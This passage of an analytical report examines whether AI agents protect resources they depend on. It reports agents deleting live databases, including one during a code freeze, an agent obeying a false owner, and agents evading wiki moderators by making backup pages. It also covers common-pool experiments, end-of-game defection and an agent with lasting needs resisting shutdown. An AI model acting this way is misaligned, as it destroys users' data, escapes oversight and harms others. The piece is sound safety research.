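The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. It later said it had guessed instead of checking, and had not understood how Railway's storage behaves across environments. This explanation fits the events, though an agent's account of a past mistake does not necessarily identify the cause. The founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his complaints that Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and that the agent's access token had very broad permissions.

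The agent didn't need the database that PocketOS and its customers relied on, because its model ran elsewhere and its task concerned the test system. An agent that foresaw the damage but didn't care about the people affected would have had no reason of its own to spare the live data. The accident is therefore evidence of poor forecasting, but it doesn't show whether an agent would protect something it needed.

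An accident in July 2025 is less clear-cut. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The data were part of the system the agent was working on, so losing them could have set back its later work there. But the records were Lemkin's, and the agent could keep running without them.

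In 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the operator, Alexey Grigorev, responded by adding more backups, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion. He did not change the agent. This was reasonable because the agent did not need the database and so had no self-interested reason to be more careful next time.

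Cases like these reach the news because something broke. Nobody counts the times an agent considered a destructive command and decided against it, so the accidents are weak evidence of how often agents are careful.

### Mistakes, or nothing to lose?

This record has two plausible explanations. The agents may have made mistakes that more capable agents will stop making. Or today's agents may have no lasting stake in their own operation, so they would have little reason to protect it even if they could perfectly predict the effects of their actions.

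The database accidents fit the first explanation well. The agent at PocketOS misunderstood the storage system, and the one at DataTalks.Club was cleaning up after an earlier error. Ash was wrong about what its reset would achieve. Some of the remaining problems came from immature tools, such as an email program that couldn't delete a single message, and Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix such failures.

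Shapira and colleagues place their agents' understanding at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, although the agents were taking actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and rewriting their own configuration. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task. At level 3, it also recognizes when a situation is beyond its competence and hands over to a person. An agent whose understanding matched the actions it can take should disable its own tools by mistake less often.

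But Shapira and colleagues doubt that capability alone will solve everything. A language model receives instructions and other data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. This makes it hard for an agent to identify whose orders it is following, and better predictions about files and servers would not help. When the false owner asked Ash to delete its memory, Ash could presumably predict the consequences, as it had explained them a few days before.

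Some evidence for the second explanation comes from how these agents work. Ash told a tester that it remembered nothing from earlier sessions except what was in its files. OpenClaw lets agents schedule future work for themselves, but they rarely did so without instructions and usually waited to be told what to do next. When Ash's email broke, its owner repaired it. An agent in this position has little to lose from damage that comes after the current request, much like one whose task is about to end.

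If that is right, a more capable model in the same arrangement would estimate q correctly, but V would still be close to zero. The model would know exactly what a reset does and might go ahead anyway. Ash's behaviour is some evidence for this, because it left the background programs running after it had just explained what was wrong with them.

However, agents do sometimes act to keep a resource available. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that agents overused a small volunteer-run wiki they relied on for messages, and made backup pages when its moderators deleted the agents' pages. An agent that makes backups is planning ahead, but it is protecting its own access and may still wear out the shared system that provides it.

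Both explanations overlook that developers trained these models to be helpful. The agents were therefore not indifferent, and a tendency to please the person asking may have outweighed everything else. Ash reset its email for someone who had asked repeatedly. An indifferent agent with a long-running goal would have less reason to agree, and might protect its tools better than Ash did. But it would also lack the concern for users that presumably prevents some accidents with data the agent doesn't need.

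Researchers could test this better by telling an agent, accurately, that an act will disable one of its tools, and varying how much work it still has to do with that tool. If agents cause damage mainly by mistake, the warning should prevent most of it, however much work remains. If the problem is that they have no stake in the tool, they should be careful only when they have a lot left to do. The cases so far can't distinguish between these explanations because they differ in too many ways at once. Experiments in which groups of agents share a resource over many rounds come closer to this test, since their designers can control how much each agent stands to lose later.

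## Do groups of AI agents preserve a resource they all need?

Researchers who give a group of agents a shared resource can set how fast it renews and how much each agent needs, and can calculate what a self-interested agent should do. If the agents ruin the resource, this calculation helps show whether they acted against their own interests or had no reason to hold back. Theory predicts some overuse, because each user bears only part of the damage it does. The experiments test whether AI agents do at least as well as selfish users who plan ahead.

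### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an experiment that much later work builds on. Five agents running the same language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, before the next month begins. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

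A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 for each agent, which adds up to 120 tons each over the twelve months of a complete run. Agents that empty the lake in the first month average only 20 tons each. Piatti and colleagues also ran two versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river.

*Cooperate or Collapse* tested fifteen models, running each five times in every version of the simulation. GPT-4o did best, and its groups preserved the resource for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, and Qwen-110B, the best of the models with downloadable weights, in 20%. GPT-4 succeeded once in fifteen runs, and none of the others in the main comparison succeeded at all. Several models used up the resource in the first month of every run. A later replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*,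 largely reproduced the finding that bigger models do better.

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions from the four most successful models' runs, overuse rose by 22%. More than half of the agents' messages had been negotiation, and most conversations had settled on a catch the lake could sustain. Everyone's catch was public, so the agents could also see who broke an agreement. Some of their restraint may have come from concern about how the others would react, as well as from their own need for fish.

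Many of the failures seem to come from poor forecasting. When models chose a catch without group discussion, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memories saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and groups survived four months longer on average. The researchers meant this as a moral prompt, to make agents ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they had struggled to work out, so it may have helped mainly by sparing them the calculation.

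In one variation, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare, and it knew nothing of the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after talking with the others. It may have learned that it needed the fish to last, or it may have yielded to social pressure.

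### An energy reserve with no conversation

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues removed the social pressure in *Draining the Energy Commons*, where four copies of one model each manage a site that produces and uses electricity. By day, each site has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which its agent can store in a private battery or contribute to a shared reserve. At night the site needs 10 kWh, but the agent can switch off up to 3 kWh of that. An agent that stores its whole surplus and switches nothing off is therefore 2.75 kWh short each night once it has used the battery's initial charge.

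The agents can request the missing electricity from the reserve. If they request more than it holds, each receives the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the utility at a high price.

The researchers told each agent to maintain its own operation for as long as the run lasted. They warned it that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce future capacity for everyone, but did not ask it to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past choices, and they did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds. Nobody could punish them or judge their conduct, so they had little reason for restraint other than their own need for electricity and any concern for others from their training.

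The reserve renews by the same rule as the fish in Clark's model. It gains rS(1 − S/K) a day, where S is the energy it holds, K its capacity and r the renewal rate. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and largest, at rK/4, when it is half full. The reserve starts half full, with 30 kWh of a 60 kWh capacity. With r at 0.611, it gains 9.17 kWh a day at that level but only about 5.1 kWh when it holds 10, so a group that draws the reserve far below half finds it increasingly hard to restore. Heavy use also reduces the capacity, as in a battery.

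Together the four agents are short of 11 kWh a night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues divided this demand by the peak daily renewal and changed only the renewal rate to produce four conditions:

- abundance, with a ratio of 0.8 and peak renewal of 13.75 kWh;
- equality, with a ratio of 1.0 and peak renewal of 11 kWh;
- scarcity, with a ratio of 1.1 and peak renewal of 10 kWh;
- greater scarcity, with a ratio of 1.2 and peak renewal of 9.17 kWh.

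Even in the last condition, the agents could have kept the reserve going with small cuts. Together they needed about 1.8 kWh a night more than it could renew, so it would have lasted if each had used roughly half a kilowatt-hour less. Once the reserve was empty, each would have to buy or do without the full 2.75 kWh every night.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, running each model ten times in each condition. The reserve renews fastest at half of its current capacity. They measured the *reserve gap*, which is the average shortfall below that level, as a fraction of the level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

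The gap was zero for all three models in abundance. At equality, it was zero for GPT and Grok and 0.005 for Gemini. These results are weak evidence of restraint, because the rules prevent an agent from requesting more than it still needs that night. When renewal is abundant, agents that store their own surplus can't drain the reserve. Under scarcity, all three models drained it.

| Model | Gap at ratio 1.1 | Gap at ratio 1.2 | Early requests at 1.2, relative to peak renewal | Average round when the reserve first ran out at 1.2 |
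|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 | 1.04 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 | 1.48 | 17.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 1.11 | 14.3 |

The early requests are averages over the first twelve rounds. At a ratio of 1.1, the models' average reserves fell below half capacity between rounds 8 and 12. At 1.2, they fell below half between rounds 5 and 7, and the reserve effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs. The agents paid for this themselves, because they had to buy electricity from the utility, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

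### Were the agents impatient?

Selfishness alone doesn't explain these results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated a benchmark in which separate users with a discount factor of 0.95 keep the reserve at or above half capacity in all four conditions, as a single planner for all four sites would.

At a ratio of 1.2, the separate users' calculated gap is 0.038 with a discount factor of 0.93, 0.326 with 0.92 and 0.582 with 0.90. The AI agents' gaps match those of users with factors between about 0.90 and 0.92. Small differences in the factor compound over time, so service ten rounds ahead keeps about 60% of its value with a discount factor of 0.95 but only 35% with 0.90.

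The agents behaved as if they valued the future less than a patient, selfish user of the resource would, but impatience may not be the cause. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not measure a discount factor inside the models, and they note that limited planning, misunderstanding of the renewal rule or poor coordination could produce the same pattern.

Grok's results also fit a rule under which each agent meets tonight's need without considering the future or how much the reserve has left. Each agent stores its whole surplus, requests whatever it still lacks and never switches anything off. By the study's equations, a group following this rule would request 1.11 times peak renewal in the early rounds. Its reserve would fall below half capacity in about round 5 and run out in about round 14, which is almost exactly what happened in the Grok groups.

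The instructions may have contributed. They described the renewable source as supplying more when the reserve had room and nothing when it was full, so an agent could reasonably have concluded that drawing the reserve down would make it refill faster. But below half capacity, the inflow shrank as the reserve emptied. Each agent saw the inflow expected for the current round but no record of earlier rounds, so it could not notice the decline.

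Another test counts against the idea that the agents have a fixed degree of impatience. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised both the renewal rate and the demand, keeping their ratio at 1.2. The agents' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72, while separate users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.19. Impatience could explain this only if the agents had become much more impatient just because the amounts of electricity changed. It seems at least as likely that they misjudged how the reserve works.

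The study has other limits. It used one set of instructions and groups of four identical models, and it did not test ways to prevent depletion. The calculated users follow simple policies with fixed fractions, and the search for their best choices is approximate. The calculation also assumes an endless future, while the runs stopped after 24 rounds. However, the agents did not know when the runs would end, so they could not have planned around it.

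The agents also didn't depend entirely on the reserve, because the utility could sell electricity to replace it. The researchers called this electricity expensive but didn't tell the agents the price. An agent that guessed the price was tolerable had less reason to preserve the reserve.

### Hundreds of agents

In a group of four, each agent bears an unusually large share of the consequences of its actions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied groups of up to 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). Asking a model for every decision would have been expensive, so they had each model write a strategy in words and turn it into a program that could play the whole game. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for both selfish strategies and strategies concerned with the group.

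In their common-pool game, each agent chooses in each of 20 rounds between restrained extraction and intensive extraction, which yields twice as much. Regrowth replaces what the agents take if they are all restrained, but if they all extract intensively in the first round, the resource is permanently depleted.

The game's equations show why group size matters. Starting from a full stock, a single intensive user reduces the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. The user doubles its immediate take in both cases but bears much less of the damage in the larger group.

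In groups of four, Gemini's strategies did well in every mixture, including all-selfish groups. This is some of the best evidence that self-interest can protect a shared resource. In groups of 64, however, even Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only about half of the possible benefit. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies still did well in large groups with no selfish strategies.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. When the users' agents played in groups of four, 56% of users ended up with group-minded agents, and the population achieved 91% of the possible benefit. In groups of 64, 19% did, and the population achieved 15% of the possible benefit. Small groups sometimes consisted entirely of cooperative agents, which did so well that other users copied them. Large groups were much less likely to consist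 entirely of cooperative agents.

These percentages depend on how strongly users respond to success, but larger groups carried a greater risk throughout. The model also leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, and its agents can't talk to one another. It therefore shows how competition could wear away restraint, but doesn't predict how quickly real users would switch.

Selfish Gemini strategies succeeded in this game, but four copies of the same model drained the reserve in the energy experiment. The two games differ in many ways, but what the model was told and how it made its choices seem especially relevant. Willis and colleagues gave the model a full description of the game and asked it to plan a strategy for all the rounds. The energy agents received a vague account of renewal and chose one round at a time. In the energy experiment, Gemini may have had the ability to protect a resource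 in its own interest, but not the information or opportunity to use that ability.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents competed and fought over resources while drawing on a common biosphere. The agents depleted the biosphere less when they knew its current state and had a record of how honest their neighbors had been.

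### Agents that write their own laws

Human communities often protect shared resources by making rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let AI agents try this in a version of the GovSim fishery. Five agents could propose laws written as short programs, preview their effects and adopt them by majority vote. The laws could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings.

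Rehm tested eight models over twelve rounds, with 40 runs in each condition. In the most favorable condition, the lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed only 35. The share of groups that reached the end without anyone starving was 52.5% without lawmaking and 75% with it. The improvement is promising but uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

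Lawmaking did little to prevent starvation when fish were scarce. In a second condition, each group needed the entire supply, and only 5% of groups avoided starvation, whether or not they had laws. In the harshest condition, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, too little for five agents. None of the groups without laws avoided starvation, and only 2.5% of those with laws did.

The agents proposed ways to save the fishery but usually voted them down. Nearly half of their proposals were catch limits, and about 35% of these passed. Laws that would expel a member identified in the preview made up 17% of proposals, but fewer than 2% of these passed. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on almost identical versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later.

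Two changes each raised the success rate in the harshest condition from 2.5% to 27.5%. When agents could reason at greater length, eleven groups succeeded, all of which had expelled members. When groups instead started with 100 units in a common treasury, eleven also succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members because they could share out the savings.

An agent that protects a resource may still harm others who rely on it. Expelling a member reduces demand on the fishery, but the expelled member loses access. Similarly, an agent that needed a power grid might keep it stable by cutting off other users.

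### Do more capable models do better?

GovSim and its replication suggest that they do, but later results are mixed. Longer reasoning helped Rehm's agents under severe scarcity. In the energy experiment, it reduced Gemini's gap at a ratio of 1.2 from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not clearly improve the results for GPT or Grok. Rehm also cites several reports that models with stronger reasoning or greater overall capability cooperate less in social dilemmas.

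These findings may be compatible. Better reasoning should help an agent protect a resource when doing so serves its own goal, as preserving the energy reserve would have for a patient user. But in a group of 64, a selfish agent that understands the game better may see that its own restraint makes almost no difference, and would then show less of it.

Many of the models in the 2026 experiments are small, inexpensive versions. Their mistakes are weak evidence about the strongest current models, which may apply renewal rules much better. The effect of group size is more likely to persist in stronger models, because it follows from how losses are divided among the agents.

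### The strain on Wikimedia

Outside the laboratory, AI developers make heavy use of articles, images and data from Wikipedia and its sister projects to train models, and their programs burden the servers that supply this material. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the projects, attributes a 50% increase in its bandwidth use since January 2024 largely to bots.

Bots' requests also cost more to serve than people's. According to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People often request popular pages, which nearby servers store, while bots are more likely to request material that has to come from the main data centers.

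Holt's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation linked a partial outage in May to agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to the Foundation's figures, given in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the agents sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, a free database of facts. The Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to the outage, when half of outside queries to the Wikidata service timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

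AI developers as a group would lose a valuable source if the projects declined, but each developer gets the full benefit of its own crawling and bears little of the cost, because donors pay for the servers. Developers and agents also have less to lose from an outage than their heavy use suggests, because a developer keeps what it has already downloaded and an agent looking up a fact may need the service for only a few seconds.

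The projects also need people to write and maintain them. Human page views on Wikipedia between March and August 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. If fewer readers eventually means fewer volunteers and donors, the projects could get less new material even while their servers keep running.

This case shows that heavy users can strain a system they value, but not what any agent was thinking. Many crawlers are simple programs that don't decide how much load to cause. The Foundation is also cautious about how much the agents contributed to the outage.

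### From a toy reserve to a power grid

In the energy experiment, agents did not protect the reserve they needed once doing so required a small sacrifice. Selfish users who were patient enough and understood the rules well would have protected it. Whether AI agents would protect a real grid is harder to judge, because a grid fails in different ways.

Users can run down a fishery or an energy reserve over many rounds. But a power grid stores little energy compared with what flows through it, so an agent is more likely to damage it through a sudden swing in demand than by gradually taking too much. The agent's past use may give no warning, and the agent may not get a second round to correct a mistake.

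Real grids also have operators who can limit demand or disconnect a dangerous load. These controls may prevent a careless agent from causing a disaster, but like quick repairs after a blackout, they also reduce what the agent expects to lose.

The experiments also leave out bystanders, such as a hospital on the same power supply. When the energy reserve runs out, only the four agents that drained it lose service, so the experiments can't show whether the agents' need for power would protect anyone else.

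It is also unclear which group size best represents a grid. A grid may have millions of users, which suggests that any one of them has little reason to hold back, but most of them cannot bring it down. An agent controlling a large computing campus might be able to, and would lose its own work if it did. As long as it still had work to finish, its position could be closer to that of one user among four than one among millions.

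## What happens once the agent's task is finished?

An agent needs the power grid only while it has work to do there. In the base case of the decision rule, the resource was worth 10 in each of 20 future periods, and the agent refrained from damaging it because the expected loss of about 12 exceeded the gain of 5. With two periods left and everything else unchanged, the future value falls to about 18.5 and the expected loss to about 1.9, so the agent damages the resource.

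The agent starts to accept the risk when a quarter of the job remains, because the expected loss falls from just above 5 with six periods left to about 4.3 with five. If it had the same opportunity in every period and applied the rule afresh each time, it would act five times, with about a 41% chance of destroying the resource. A larger gain would make it start sooner, with fourteen periods left if the gain were 10.

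Sharing the resource can make agents act much sooner. Suppose ten agents each have this opportunity in every period and know when the work ends. In the last period none has a reason to hold back, and ten separate 10% risks leave the resource only a 35% chance of surviving. Each agent can foresee this one period earlier, so it expects little more from the resource and acts in that period too. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to every earlier period. With these numbers, an agent's expected loss from acting never rises much above 2. All ten therefore act in the first period, although one agent alone would have held back for the first fifteen.

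Backward induction requires the agent to know when its work will end. If it knows only that the work has a 5% chance of stopping after each period, this has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.95. The resource is then worth 190 to the agent, and it is still worth 190 after a hundred periods if the work is still going. An operator could preserve some restraint by not telling the agent when the job will end, though an agent that can see its own progress may work it out.

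### Damage that appears after the work is done

Slow damage can escape the agent's concern even on the first day of a job. If the damage takes m periods to appear, the agent loses only the value of the periods after that:

v(dᵐ⁺¹ + … + dⁿ)

The expected loss is zero once the delay, m, reaches the number of periods the agent has left, n. In the base case, a delay of ten periods reduces the expected loss from about 12 to about 4.6. This is less than the gain, so the agent acts even with all 20 periods ahead of it.

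An agent's computing can cause power swings that slowly wear out a turbine shaft. If the shaft breaks two years later, an agent that needed only a month of computing loses nothing. Better forecasting wouldn't make the agent more careful and might make it less careful, because an agent that wrongly feared an immediate failure would have a reason to limit the swings.

An indifferent agent is less dangerous after it finishes its task than when it is close to finishing. It no longer has any use for the grid, but it also has nothing to gain from a shortcut that endangers the grid. The remaining danger comes from what it has already started, such as the background programs that Ash left running after reporting its job complete. An agent whose goal ends with the job has no reason of its own to go back and stop them.

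### Whose need outlasts the task?

Whether the need survives completion depends on what the agent's goal counts.

- An agent with a single bounded task, such as training one model, needs the grid until the model is ready and not afterwards.
- An agent trained on separate episodes practices on self-contained runs, each of which ends with a score. Damage that appears after the score can't lower it, so the training gives the agent no reason to avoid such damage. Its need will usually end with the episode, although training doesn't guarantee that the goal it learns stops there.
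- An agent whose goal never ends, such as keeping a service online, goes on needing the grid. Impatience or a large enough gain can still outweigh that need.
- An agent with copies or successors has a lasting need only if its goal counts what they achieve. If it works for an hour and hands its notes to the next copy, it has a reason to protect next month's power when the goal is the whole project, but not when the goal is its own hour of work.

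How developers divide up a job can therefore matter as much as how long the job is. Suppose twenty agents work through the base case in turn, and each cares only about its own period. Each would accept the risk, and the chance that the resource is destroyed by the end would be 88%. With a single agent that cared about the whole job, the chance would be 41%.

An agent may never finish a goal that looks bounded. For example, an agent told to make sure that a trained model is safely stored can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because the file might be corrupt or somebody might delete it tomorrow. If the goal includes no penalty for further effort, checking once more or guarding the storage is always slightly better than stopping. The agent would therefore still need electricity and working disks long after its operators thought it had finished.

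An agent that still needs electricity after finishing its task might avoid damaging the grid, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off, like Omohundro's chess robot, and perhaps to secure its own power supply. A designer could prevent this by asking only for a file delivered by Friday, or by penalizing continued effort. Either change would also remove the agent's reason to care whether the grid works after the task is done.

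### What a short horizon gains and loses

The same trade-off applies to short horizons in general. An agent that cares only about the next few hours has little reason to gather money, computers or influence, because the benefits take time to arrive. It also has little reason to maintain a power grid, since those benefits come later too.

AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone would also doom itself. It acknowledges that dependence would not restrain a system without long-term goals, but says such a system would also have less reason to take control of resources.

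That is a fair reply about deliberate takeover, which requires an agent to accept losses now to gain power later. It doesn't cover accidents, which require neither ambition nor a long plan. An agent might lift the power cap in the last hour of a computing job to save twenty minutes, and the resulting blackout would be as large as if the agent had been trying to seize the grid. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was doing routine work.

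An agent with a short task may have fewer chances to cause an accident, and its operators may give it access to fewer systems. But narrow access is an external control that would also make an agent with a long horizon safer. A developer who worries mainly about permanent loss of control might still prefer short horizons, since people can repair most accidents. That developer should expect and plan for carelessness toward the end of each task.

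### Do language models stop holding back near the end?

An ideal experiment would give a single agent a resource it needs, tell it exactly how much work remains, and vary only that amount. The available evidence falls short of this. It comes mostly from games with other players, where an agent may hold back because it expects them to retaliate.

Games with a shared resource are also hard to interpret because emptying the resource at the end can be the best plan for the whole group. In the common-pool game that Willis and colleagues studied, total reward is highest if everyone is restrained for nineteen rounds and then takes everything in the twentieth. By the game's equations, each agent ends up with 42 units instead of 40, a 5% gain. A perfectly cooperative group would therefore destroy the resource, because it has no value in the game after round 20.

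The clearest drops in cooperation near the end come from games without a shared resource. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games that included the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The models knew there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly 100% of the time at first and still did so 57% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

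Gemini's sudden change shows that a model can use a known end to decide when to stop cooperating. The model did not carry backward induction very far, or it would have stopped long before round 10. Other experiments found an earlier decline. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent moved slightly toward selfish play in round 9 and made exactly the best selfish choice in the final round. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation among three agents collapsed in the last rounds of a ten-round game.

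The end of a game has little effect on how some models play. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their own money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more out of 20 when the end was uncertain than when it was known. But it generally gave as much in the last round as before, even when the instructions identified that round. Its choices seemed to depend on the type of game rather than on reasoning about the final round. Smaller models gave about the same whether the end was known or uncertain.

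*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* describes a similar contrast between developers' models. Gemini referred to the time horizon in 94% of its explanations, while OpenAI's model mentioned it less often as the expected game got shorter. OpenAI's model always cooperated when the game was most likely to stop after each round.

When players don't know when a game will end, restraint can last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) hid the length of a fifteen-round prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. But a hidden end doesn't guarantee restraint. In the energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the reserves were still drained.

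A selfish agent may also hold back in the last round if overuse hurts it at once. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play a common-pool game of one to five rounds in which crowding immediately lowered everyone's return. The models' choices suggested almost no concern for the environment or the other player, but self-interest alone gave them a reason to limit what they took. Similarly, an agent has a selfish reason to avoid a shortcut that would trip the power supply it depends on within seconds, until the last moments of its work.

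Some capable models drop their restraint when they know the end is near, while others don't. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the agent's own need for a resource. Results for one model also may not hold for its successor. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's.

### Rewarding an agent for keeping later tasks possible

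If an agent stops caring about damage because nothing comes after its task, designers could give it a reason to consider later tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes an added reward for being able to carry out possible later tasks from whatever state the agent leaves behind. People may want other work done later in the same place, and an agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it afterwards.

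Krakovna and colleagues assume that every state of the environment is equally likely to be the goal of the next task. A goal N steps away is worth γᴺ, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.90, and a goal that the agent has put out of reach is worth nothing. The added reward is the average of these values, multiplied by a weight. The agent receives it in full when it finishes and a small share at each step before that. They used the highest weight that still let the agent do its current job.

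An older method rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting point. This method fails if the task requires any irreversible step. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, and once the agent has broken one, it loses no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire. Judging actions by their effect on possible later tasks distinguishes the two, because a fire rules out far more of those tasks than a broken egg does.

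But the added reward can make an agent interfere with other people. If somebody is about to eat a dish of sushi, the agent gains by taking it away, because eating the sushi would make every later task that involves it impossible. An agent working on a power grid might likewise stop operators from retiring an old power station because some possible later task would use it.

Krakovna and colleagues correct this with a *baseline*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed the baseline since the start. The agent gets credit for a later task only to the extent that both could do it, and the amount depends on how fast the slower one could finish. The agent no longer gets credit for saving the sushi, because the person would have eaten it by default. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in environments where chance plays no part,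 this removes the incentive to interfere.

The baseline also limits the trade-off between caring for infrastructure and seeking power. Since the slower of the two agents sets the value, an agent gets no extra reward for being better placed for later tasks than it would have been by default. Taking over the grid therefore adds no reward, although wrecking it still reduces the agent's reward.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, simple simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person. In the others, the quickest route breaks a vase or pushes boxes where the agent can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run.

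| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Later tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Later tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Only the version with a baseline avoided both side effects and interference. The exact calculation needed too much memory to handle the room with three boxes. The neural network could handle that room but still caused about one side effect per run.

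The method can also deal with delayed harm, depending on when the comparison starts. Suppose an agent opens the door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Some related methods restart the comparison at every step. Once the door is open, a broken vase becomes the default outcome, and the agent has no reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues compare with a world in which the agent never opened the door, so the agent still has a reason to close it.

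Applying this to a power grid would be much harder. Nobody can list every possible state of a grid, so designers would have to choose which later tasks count, and the agent would protect only what those tasks require. "Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline for an agent that already runs part of the system, because stopping could cause a blackout. Krakovna and colleagues leave open both the choice of baseline and the extension to environments with chance events.

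A later paper, *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), uses a related idea to make robots more efficient. A robot receives a series of tasks one at a time and estimates how its current actions will affect the effort needed for later tasks. In one example, a robot had to clear away a block before placing another. A planner that considered only the current task put the unwanted block on a blue region needed for the next task, and then had to move it again. The anticipatory planner put in slightly more effort at first to place the block out of the way.

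This robot has more work to come, so it avoids the side effect to protect its own later tasks and doesn't need a baseline to imagine them. Operators could create the same motive by making one agent responsible for a site over many jobs. But that longer horizon would also restore the reasons to gather power that a short one had removed.

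## Which harms fall on things the agent does not need?

Even an agent with decades of work ahead of it needs only some of the things that people need. In the decision rule, v is what a resource is worth to the agent in each period. If v is zero, the agent's expected loss is also zero, however likely the damage and however badly it hurts others, so any gain is reason enough to act. A longer horizon or better forecasting doesn't change this, because the agent still loses nothing in any period.

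A very small need restrains the agent little more than no need at all. If the resource in the base case were worth 0.1 per period instead of 10, its whole future value would be about 1.2. The agent would then take a gain of 5 even if doing so were certain to destroy the resource.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an extreme example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. People ask a powerful AI system to cure ocean acidification, and its cure uses up atmospheric oxygen that they need to breathe. Gas turbines need oxygen to burn their fuel, so a system that relied on them for electricity would have a reason of its own to look for a different cure. A system that ran on solar power and could do without people would have no such reason.

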